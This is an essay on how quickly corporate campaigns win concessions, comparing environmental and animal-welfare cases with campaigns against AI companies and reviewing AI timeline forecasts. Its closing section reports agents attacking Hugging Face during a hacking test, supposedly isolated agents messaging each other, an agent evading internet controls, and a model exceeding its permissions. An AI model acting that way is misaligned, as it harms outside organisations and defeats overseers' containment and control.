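Two scandals hit Citigroup in the summer of 2002, one over its help in financing Enron, the energy company, and the other over tainted research published by its brokerage. In *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (C)* (Baron and Yurday, 2004), Hogue dates the campaign's progress from that summer, but she also says that RAN's activists were by then at their most effective. In April 2003 RAN began a large advertising campaign that urged cardholders to destroy their cards. *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists* (Lobe, 2003) reports that RAN declared a truce one week later in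 return for new commitments. The full policy followed in January 2004, three years and nine months after the letter.

The Enron scandal is the clearest trigger event among these cases. RAN could not have caused it, and without it the talks might have gone on for years. But a group that first contacted Citigroup in the summer of 2002 would have had no trained students and no list of cardholders willing to act.

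Citigroup also conceded less than RAN had asked for. According to Fortune, it promised not to finance projects that degrade critical natural habitats, set up funds for renewable energy and sustainable forestry, and agreed to report the emissions from power projects it financed. It enforced the forest rules at least once. In March 2005, RAN's *Citigroup Commended For Enforcing Environmental Policy* (2005) praised it for requiring a timber client in Southeast Asia to obtain independent certification. In 2011, RAN accused the bank of breaking its word because it had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industry the year before. But by Fortune's account, Citigroup had promised to report emissions, not to stop financing fossil fuels. If so, the most expensive part of the original demand was still unmet after eleven years.

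### An ask that needed an invention

In 1980 cosmetics companies tested products by dripping them into rabbits' eyes, a procedure called the Draize test. On 15 April that year Henry Spira, an American animal-rights campaigner, ran a full-page advertisement in The New York Times asking how many rabbits Revlon blinded for beauty's sake (Moran and Locke 2014, *Beauty and the Beasts*). He had won a campaign against a museum in 1977 and then built a coalition that eventually included 400 groups, according to The New York Times' *Henry Spira, 71, Animal Rights Crusader*.

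The philosopher Peter Singer writes that Spira persuaded Revlon to give $750,000 over three years to a search for alternatives, and that other leading cosmetics companies soon followed. But Revlon kept testing on animals until the second half of 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Confronting Animal Rights Activism* (1989) reported in December that eleven major cosmetics firms, including Avon and Christian Dior, had stopped animal testing within four months. By then companies could use computer models and cell cultures for some of the same purposes.

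The people involved disagreed about why Avon stopped testing on animals. Avon said it stopped when it judged one of the laboratory methods satisfactory, and Spira agreed that it was already phasing out its tests. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which had called a worldwide boycott of Avon in March 1989, pointed out that companies had been predicting a phase-out for years and that Avon acted only after the boycott. The two explanations can both be true, since a boycott may determine when a company makes a change that new technology has made practical.

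Revlon's is the best example of multi-cycle escalation among these cases. Meeting the first demand cost the company $250,000 a year and helped pay for the methods that made a ban on animal testing practical. The sequence still took more than nine years, because researchers had to develop those methods and companies had to satisfy themselves that products were safe. The French cosmetics company L'Oréal had also paid for such research but was still testing on animals at the end of 1989.

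The movement disagreed about what to ask for next. PETA wanted Avon to drop suppliers that tested ingredients on animals, and threatened a new boycott. Spira and the heads of several animal charities, including the Humane Society, condemned boycotts of companies that had been responsive, arguing that companies would stop cooperating if campaigns kept attacking them. PETA saw no reason to let companies shift the testing to their suppliers, and neither side could show what Avon would do.

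### Twenty years of the soy moratorium

In 2006 Brazil's main soybean traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. A Greenpeace campaign had nearly set off a boycott by large buyers, especially in Europe, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). A later version of the pact covered land cleared after July 2008.

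The traders had nothing to build and could keep buying from existing fields. Most of the cost fell on farmers. Brazilian law lets them clear 20% of their land in the Amazon, but the pact ruled out soy from newly cleared land even when the clearing was legal. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) reports a study in *Science* that found the moratorium cut deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity.

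The farmers' political allies eventually made the promise expensive for the traders too. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law denying tax benefits to companies that took part in such pacts. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the traders' association, Abiove, announced its withdrawal on 5 January. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the law lowered π(x_D), the profit a company makes while keeping its promise, and the threat of a boycott was no longer enough to make keeping it worthwhile.

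In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but that states could withhold tax benefits from companies that joined it. Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental* reports that Abiove's president thinks his members are unlikely to return. The Science study estimates that the end of the moratorium could lead to 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over the next decade. The moratorium lasted nearly twenty years, which is long for a corporate pledge, but it never became law, so its opponents only had to make it more expensive for companies to take part.

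### How often companies give in

The famous cases all ended in some kind of concession, but most boycotts don't. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, assembled 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, with 189 targets. He reports that past studies estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. These concessions can be small. In one of King's examples, Toyota withdrew a television advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses.

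King measured the damage to the target's share price and the press coverage over the following six months, which helps to estimate the campaigners' leverage but does not show how long a typical concession takes. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), the average target lost 0.5% of its share price when activists announced the boycott, and a further 0.7% on each later day of national coverage. Two such days would bring the loss to 1.9%, which is within the 1% to 5% that *Corporate Campaigns* assumes for a successful campaign. King found between zero and six later articles per boycott. Even if all six appeared on different days, the loss would be 4.7%, so only the most heavily covered boycotts would come near the top of that range.

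The choice of target matters a lot. Companies high in Fortune magazine's ranking of the most admired firms drew 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King thinks they do better to concede early. Spare financial resources help a company absorb the loss. His earlier study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that boycotted companies were more likely to concede when they got a lot of press attention, and that boycotts had more influence on companies whose sales or reputation had recently fallen. Citigroup was in that position in 2002.

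A quarter is probably too high for campaigns in general, because King's sample contains only boycotts that a national newspaper reported. Baron (2003), one of the two economists behind the model of demands and threats, wrote that the boycotts people remember are generally the ones that worked, and that complete data would probably show most of them failing. If RAN had given up on Home Depot in 1994, few people would now know about its campaign. The same bias makes campaigns look quicker than they are, because a campaign that has achieved nothing in eight years has no concession date and can't appear in a table of durations.

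Suppose every attempt takes two years and has a one-in-four chance of success. A group that can campaign against only one company at a time should expect to need four attempts, or eight years, to get its first win. So "a decade per step" can be nearly right for a small group even if each successful campaign takes only two years. A movement that can campaign against four companies at once has a 68% chance of at least one win in the first two years, if the outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, since Lowe's gave in because Home Depot had, and a company that sees its rivals hold out may hold out too.

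Campaigners may also have less influence on concessions than it appears. Ron Jarvis, who oversaw wood purchasing at Home Depot, told Fortune that RAN had not changed the company's path but had brought the issue to senior management very quickly. Companies have a reason to say this, since admitting that pressure works invites more of it, while campaigners have a reason to claim credit. If Jarvis was right, a campaign demanding something a company has no intention of doing would take longer than any of the campaigns above, or fail.

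### Which of the conditions an AI company meets

When Greenpeace campaigned against Nestlé in 2010, the company had a famous chocolate bar to protect, other palm oil suppliers, managers who could cancel a contract quickly and no factories to rebuild. Greenpeace had also been working on the issue for years. Each of the slower campaigns lacked at least one of these advantages, and some of them apply to campaigns against AI companies.

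Campaigns can win against companies without a consumer brand, though companies with one are easier targets. Boise Cascade, a forest-products company, fought RAN harder than any retailer did. In September 2003 it agreed to stop buying wood from endangered forests, after RAN had persuaded customers including Kinko's, L.L. Bean and the University of Texas to cancel all or part of their contracts. Lowe's chief executive also called Boise's to help settle the dispute. An AI company with a popular chatbot is vulnerable in the way Nestlé was, but one that sells mainly to other businesses is more like Boise, and campaigners would have to recruit its customers first.

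Whether a company has a substitute available depends on the demand. A company that needs a safety policy can copy the form of one a rival has published. If it agrees not to train a larger model, it can keep selling the ones it has, much as the soy traders kept buying from old fields, though it gives up whatever the next model would have earned. A company asked to prove that a powerful model is safe before releasing it may be closer to Revlon's position in 1980, when nobody had a replacement for testing on rabbits. Spira asked Revlon for research money first, and the company made the costly concession nine years later.

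The head of an AI company can probably stop a training run by giving an order, but campaigners would first have to reach that person. It took the Rainforest Action Network more than two years to reach the head of Citigroup.

Physical capital affects AI companies differently from egg producers. An AI company that agreed to stop a training run could do so within days, because stopping requires no new buildings. But AI companies have already paid for chips and data centres, or signed contracts for them, and some of that capacity would stand idle. That cost would make them less willing to agree.

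Preparation is harder to judge. The Midas Project ran its first campaign in 2024, while RAN had dealt with Home Depot for six years before the redwood announcement. Some of that experience transfers to new targets, as RAN used its Home Depot method on Citigroup almost immediately, but the bank still held out for three years.

Competition between companies could matter more than any of these. Home Depot objected to fixed deadlines because it feared losing business to chains that still sold old-growth wood, but its customers could easily accept another kind of timber. If an AI company held back a better model, its customers might buy a rival's. The soy traders avoided that problem by acting together. AI companies could in principle do the same, but an agreement among competitors to limit what they buy or sell can create legal risk. Brazil's competition authority had open proceedings against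 the soy pact, some seeking compensation, until the Supreme Court ordered it to close them in August 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026). The traders had left the pact seven months earlier.

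## How much time the forecasts leave

Greenpeace got a concession from Nestlé in two months, while the Rainforest Action Network needed nearly four years to get a full policy out of Citigroup. Whether a campaign against an AI company has time for either depends on its deadline. People who discuss AI timelines have several events in mind, some of them years apart.

### Which event is the deadline

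Limits on how companies build AI have to take effect before transformative AI arrives, so a campaigner who wants a company to stop training more powerful models should treat the automation of AI research as the deadline. Once a company has an AI system that can do its research unaided, it can use that system to build stronger ones, and Mowshowitz expects systems that can do all white-collar work to follow quickly.

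A rule about releasing models may not allow more time, even though companies release models some time after training them, because a company can use a model internally without releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the most capable models now speeding up Anthropic's research are unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026. A promise not to release them would not have affected that work.

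Companies may also eventually become impossible to pressure. PauseAI argues that governments will find it harder to impose binding rules on AI companies as public infrastructure grows more dependent on their systems. A tax office that runs on a company's model will be reluctant to back any measure that might interrupt access to that model. Dependence could help campaigners for a while, though, because a company with government contracts has more to lose from a scandal.

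Staff are the other source of leverage that could disappear, though companies still need them for now. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic this autumn. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. As long as AI only makes researchers faster, a company that loses a tenth of them still loses roughly a tenth of its research labour. Staff leverage may therefore hold up well until AI can replace researchers outright, and then fall quickly.

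Hardly anyone has carefully forecast when campaigners will lose leverage over AI companies. The nearest equivalent is a forecast of what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome. He thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that this will come in 2027. He also quotes Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, who is very worried that people might lose control of the future within three to twelve months. Campaigners would probably lose leverage somewhat before the point of no return, since governments can still act after boycotts stop working.

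### In force, not merely promised

A pledge constrains a company only once the company carries it out, so campaigners have to count back from the deadline, allowing time to win the pledge and time for the company to deliver on it. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated in November 2027, and a company needs six months to define a safeguard, build it and let outsiders check it. The campaign would then have to win the pledge by May 2027. If that takes a year, the campaign would have to start by May 2026.

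AI companies often make this harder by tying a promise to a level of capability, which may arrive earlier than they expect. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

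In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, thinks Anthropic has since crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company would report within weeks on where it stands against its policy and on new safety steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

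None of this means that Anthropic broke its promise. But outsiders learned that the safeguards might be due only because the company had given METR access, and by then the models in question had existed for more than three months. Campaigners who win a promise of this kind need someone other than the company to decide when it takes effect.

### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes the most detailed forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave median dates for the automated coder of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, and put Halstead's at January 2029. All three forecasters assumed companies would go as fast as the technology allows.

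A simplified version of their method has three inputs. Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The date is very sensitive to the inputs. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04, from a METR experiment whose result METR itself thinks is too low. With that figure, the gain needs almost nine doublings, and the date moves to about May 2030.

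In November, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. METR's report was the biggest reason they brought their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, again if nobody deliberately slows development.

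That revision depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use for May in one version of their model, so there would be little sudden jump to explain. METR also warns that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and that it might exaggerate real progress, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Readers can't resolve the uncertainty themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

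Other forecasts leave more time. Early this year, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In late July, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions had a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, a less demanding standard.

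The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asked its panel between 20 April and 11 May when AGI would arrive. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Without that condition, the median would be later.

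The Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project disagree about the speed of progress, and the panel answered six months before METR reported. Their definitions don't explain why their forecasts differ so much, because the panel's is the less demanding one. Lifland and colleagues think there is a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Lee also points out that some forecasts have no definition at all. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted only "AGI 2027" in October, which gives campaigners nothing to plan around.

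OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI system that can advance research on deep learning and alignment, but it gives no probability of meeting that target. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders' predictions over the past 18 months were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. If the 15 months from the end of 2026 to OpenAI's target stretched in the same proportion, the system would arrive between March 2028 and autumn 2030. Todd also found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress most. This is a reason to give the 2050 figure less weight, though errors over 18 months are weak evidence about a forecast 23 years out.

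### How many cycles fit

The table shows how many whole campaign cycles fit between the end of 2026 and each median date, if each cycle starts when the previous one ends.

| Forecast | Event | Median or target | Ten-year cycles | Three-year cycles | One-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
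| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | November 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2029 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | January 2030 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
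| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AGI | 2050 | 2 | 7 | 23 |

Only the Institute's panel leaves room for a ten-year cycle. But these counts are misleading, because a median is only the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. The AI Futures authors also published the dates by which they gave the automated coder a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving:

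| August forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Three-year cycles that fit before each date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 0, 0, 7 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 0, 1, 14 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland's median leaves room for three one-year cycles, but his forecast put the chance that even the first would finish too late between 10% and 50%. A ten-year cycle would end after both his median and Halstead's, though both men gave it more than a 10% chance of finishing in time, while Kokotajlo gave it less than 10%. A campaigner needs these probabilities to choose between a quick ask and a slow one, and a later calculation combines them with the chance of winning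 each ask.

The November update moved the dates earlier, but the forecasters are still very uncertain. If the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 is 35–65%, the chance that it comes later is also 35–65%. In August, all three gave very little probability to what METR reported in November, which suggests that even their wide ranges can be too narrow.

### Whether strategy should follow the forecasts

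Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US (a separate organisation from PauseAI), thinks activists spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, the risk of an AI catastrophe has been too high and too close for years, and anyone who believes that should get on with lobbying and protest. She argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile. A demand to pause AI development makes sense whether the danger is two years away or ten.

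She also describes a common mistake. People drop a project that would peak in 2029 because they expect AGI sooner, then spend months looking for a faster project that turns out to be worse. They treat work as wasted unless it finishes before the median forecast date for AGI. But a project usually does some good before it finishes, and there is a fair chance that AGI will arrive after the median date.

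Elmore's critics accept much of this. One agreed that people fixate on a single year, but said they should plan for the whole range of possible dates because timing affects strategy. He argued that if the crucial decisions come before January 2029, the present American administration will make them, so campaigners need Republican allies. If the decisions come much later, training people and building organisations makes more sense. Another critic said that even someone campaigning for a pause needs to know how quickly to spend money and how soon to expect warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm the public.

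A third raised the worry that campaigning for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign that precisely. She said people are more likely to see a pause as the answer to a warning shot if they already know about the idea.

Her argument is more persuasive about what to demand than about the order in which to demand it. A call for a pause can stay the same as forecasts change. But escalating over several campaign cycles takes time, and if the early wins are worth little by themselves, the value of escalating depends on reaching the last step before the deadline. In that case, moving the median forecast from 2030 to 2027 can turn a reasonable plan into a hopeless one. If each step is useful by itself, as cage-free pledges are for hens, the same change matters much less.

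The forecasts have also moved faster than most campaigns. Kokotajlo revised his median for the automated coder twice between the end of 2025 and August 2026, from late 2029 to November 2027. A group that tied its strategy to his forecast would have rewritten it both times.

### What could lengthen or shorten the window

A negotiated slowdown would most directly lengthen the time available, and the AI Futures forecasts explicitly exclude one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved during training and proposed it as a measure of the pace of development. Perplexity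 indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared measure would make a limit easier to enforce, but companies would still have to agree on the limit.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down now so that companies have the security and risk management to slow down later, when it matters more. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself. His proposal would also delay the full automation of research, which would give campaigners more time, though less than the length of the delay suggests. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, governments and businesses would keep building those models into their work, and the companies could become harder to pressure during the pause.

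Technical limits might also slow AI progress, without anyone's agreement. METR saw no evidence of serious obstacles over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Naam thinks the slowdown is already visible in practice. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would imply. He suspects that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that can be marked automatically. Both could be right if Anthropic, the only company METR studied, differs from OpenAI, or if AI is speeding up research that people still direct.

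The window could also be shorter than the medians imply, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Cotra estimates that AI must already be multiplying researchers' labour roughly tenfold. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and its algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × E). With E unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allows for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

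In informal polls, Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but METR regards those polls as very weak evidence. If these productivity gains compound, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, a campaign that began at the end of 2026 would have to win a costly constraint and see it carried out in about the time the Rainforest Action Network took to get from nationwide protests to Home Depot's promise.

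## How quickly AI companies have given ground so far

If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right, campaigners have about a year. AI companies have responded to several public demands in less time than that, but nearly always with a document or statement that required them to give up little. They gave up the most in the summer of 2026, when they stopped training runs and held back a model within weeks of accidents involving their own systems.

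The table covers four campaigns and gives the nearest thing to a concession in each, which was not always a reply to the campaign.

| Campaign | Demand | Nearest response | Lag | Cost to the company | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project against Cognition, June 2024 | A policy on evaluating its product's risks | Rules for customers, September 2024 | 12 weeks | Almost none | Timing only, and the rules were not what the campaign asked for |
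| UK parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Clarify and honour its safety-testing pledges | An immediate denial; closer work with government testers, December 2025 | 15 weeks | Some staff time and access to models | Timing only |
| Hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, 2025 | Agree to pause if others do | Demis Hassabis's answer to a journalist | Months | None | Organisers' claim |
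| Marches on AI companies, 2026 | A public promise to pause if others do | Statements by Anthropic and OpenAI | Under six months | None unless rivals also stop | Organisers' claim, partly from private evidence |

### Cognition's rules for its customers

Johnston announced the Midas Project's campaign against Cognition on 13 June 2024, after the company had ignored his emails. He chose Cognition because it sold a risky product, lagged behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. He came from animal advocacy, where groups had started with foie gras in local restaurants and worked up to McDonald's, and he hoped to escalate in the same way, but faster. He asked Cognition for a safety policy like those leading AI companies had already published, including evaluations of what its coding agent, Devin, could do.

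Cognition instead published an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), whose changelog dates the first version to 4 September 2024, twelve weeks after the announcement. Cognition forbids customers to use its products to write malware, send spam or break the law, and encourages them to have people review the code. The policy doesn't cover how Cognition tests Devin, and the company can change it at any time.

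The AI Agent Index, an independent database, supports the impression that the campaign fell short. Its *Devin* entry lists the developer's safety policies as "Unknown" and its safety evaluations as "None", and records no outside testers. The entry probably dates from around the end of 2024, since it lists OpenAI's o1 among the models that power Devin. If so, Cognition had not met the demand after about six months.

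Software companies commonly publish rules for their users, so Cognition might well have done so without a campaign. Six months is short compared with the 22 months that the Rainforest Action Network spent campaigning over Home Depot's old-growth wood. But Johnston had chosen Cognition as an easy first step, and he asked for a commitment that required little and that other companies had already made. Cognition's dependence on other companies' models may have made the campaign harder to win, since Cognition could reasonably say that those companies were responsible for part of the testing.

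### Google's late safety report

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual report on safety testing. According to Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Fortune (2025), Google had promised the Biden administration in 2023 that it would publish such reports and repeated the promise internationally in 2024. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google's spokesperson did not address whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, although the British testers had received earlier versions of Gemini.

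Google published a report about a month after the release, after critical press coverage but before PauseAI's campaign. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the demonstration outside the company's London office as the group's biggest yet. PauseAI's British members also emailed their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter to Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) counted 60 signatories on 29 August. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties. One of them, Baroness Kidron, wanted to know when testing had happened and who had done it.

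The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. On 11 December, 15 weeks after the letter, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and named several outside firms that had tested its new model, Gemini 3. This is close to what the parliamentarians wanted. But the institute had tested Gemini models before the dispute, and only the timing connects the announcement with the letter.

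The letter did show that outsiders can hold a company to an earlier promise with little effort, since PauseAI only had to point to a principle Google had already signed, not persuade it to accept a new one. The Seoul commitments also moved much faster than egg pledges. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025, less than nine months later. The short deadline was easy to accept because the companies also decided what counted as meeting it, and Johnston found that the resulting policies claimed to manage risks but differed mostly in how vague they were.

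Companies can also respond by making campaigning harder. The show notes to Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* describe OpenAI's subpoenas against non-profit critics, including the Midas Project, which had investigated the company. A small group has to spend time and money answering a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. Baron and Diermeier's simple condition for a concession leaves out this kind of retaliation.

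### What the marchers claim to have won

Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that activists have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". A handful of other activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India also went on hunger strike that year.

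The strike won no commitment from the company. Some months later the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused, and he indicated that he would. One organiser claims that the strike led to this exchange because the strikers had been asking Hassabis the same question. That is possible, but it is also a natural question to ask the head of an AI company, and an answer in an interview doesn't commit Google to anything.

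In 2026 campaigners marched on the AI companies and asked their chief executives to promise publicly to pause if others did. One organiser says that, after one march, Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other companies verifiably did the same. OpenAI wrote that it expected coordination, including on slowing the most advanced development, to become more important. The organiser believes the protest was instrumental in OpenAI's case, for reasons he says he can't make public.

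Nobody outside can check that evidence, and the companies had their own reasons to give ground. Anthropic published its statement in June in *When AI builds itself*, alongside figures showing that its models now wrote most of its code. A company that thinks AI will soon improve itself has reason to talk about slowing down even without protests. The protests were also small. About 110 people had signed up for a march planned for 11 July. PauseAI's largest demonstration drew 300 people in London. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, da Rui and Fournes call it the biggest AI safety protest to date. Crowds of that size can't drive away many of an AI company's customers, but they could still matter through press coverage or through employees who have to walk past them.

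Campaigners need little leverage to win a conditional promise, because making one costs a company little. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion by pausing alone but only $2 billion if its rivals paused too, and it sees a 5% chance that they will. Promising to pause if they do has an expected cost of $100 million, 1% of the cost of pausing alone. But the company also sees a 95% chance that the promise will never require anything of it. If every company makes the same promise, they can all keep training without breaking it, because each is waiting for the others to pause.

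The statements may still have been useful. Once a company has said in public that it would stop if others did, campaigners can ask what proof it would need and quote it to governments that might organise an agreement. The companies have yet to agree to most of these further demands.

### The summer of accidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been undergoing a test of their hacking ability. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within ten weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps that no campaigner had got them to take.

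| Incident | What the company did | Time to the announcement | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, 20 July | Paused one type of training and held back its largest planned run of that type | 29 days | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, 30 July | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments | 32 days | Several weeks |
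| An OpenAI agent evaded internet controls during training, 20 September | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | At most 5 days | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra strayed beyond its permissions in internal tests | Shelved the release planned for October | Unknown; reported 28 September | No end date |

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the August pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) used to prepare models for release. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also stopped some internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the work didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. The pause clearly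 left computers idle and lost the company time, but it didn't prevent the launch of its flagship product.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In response, Anthropic paused only some of the settings in which it trains models, as it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Other training could continue, and The Indian Express's account of models that finished training between July and October suggests that it did.

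OpenAI's September pause went further. The company said it would halt all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, "defined broadly". Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent bypassed a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI had published its decision by 25 September.

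Three days after that, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This may be the most expensive of the decisions, since OpenAI had meant to start selling the newer model within weeks. But a company has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that does things its customers have not permitted. OpenAI could also use the model internally, unless its September pause prevented that.

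#### Who or what caused the pauses

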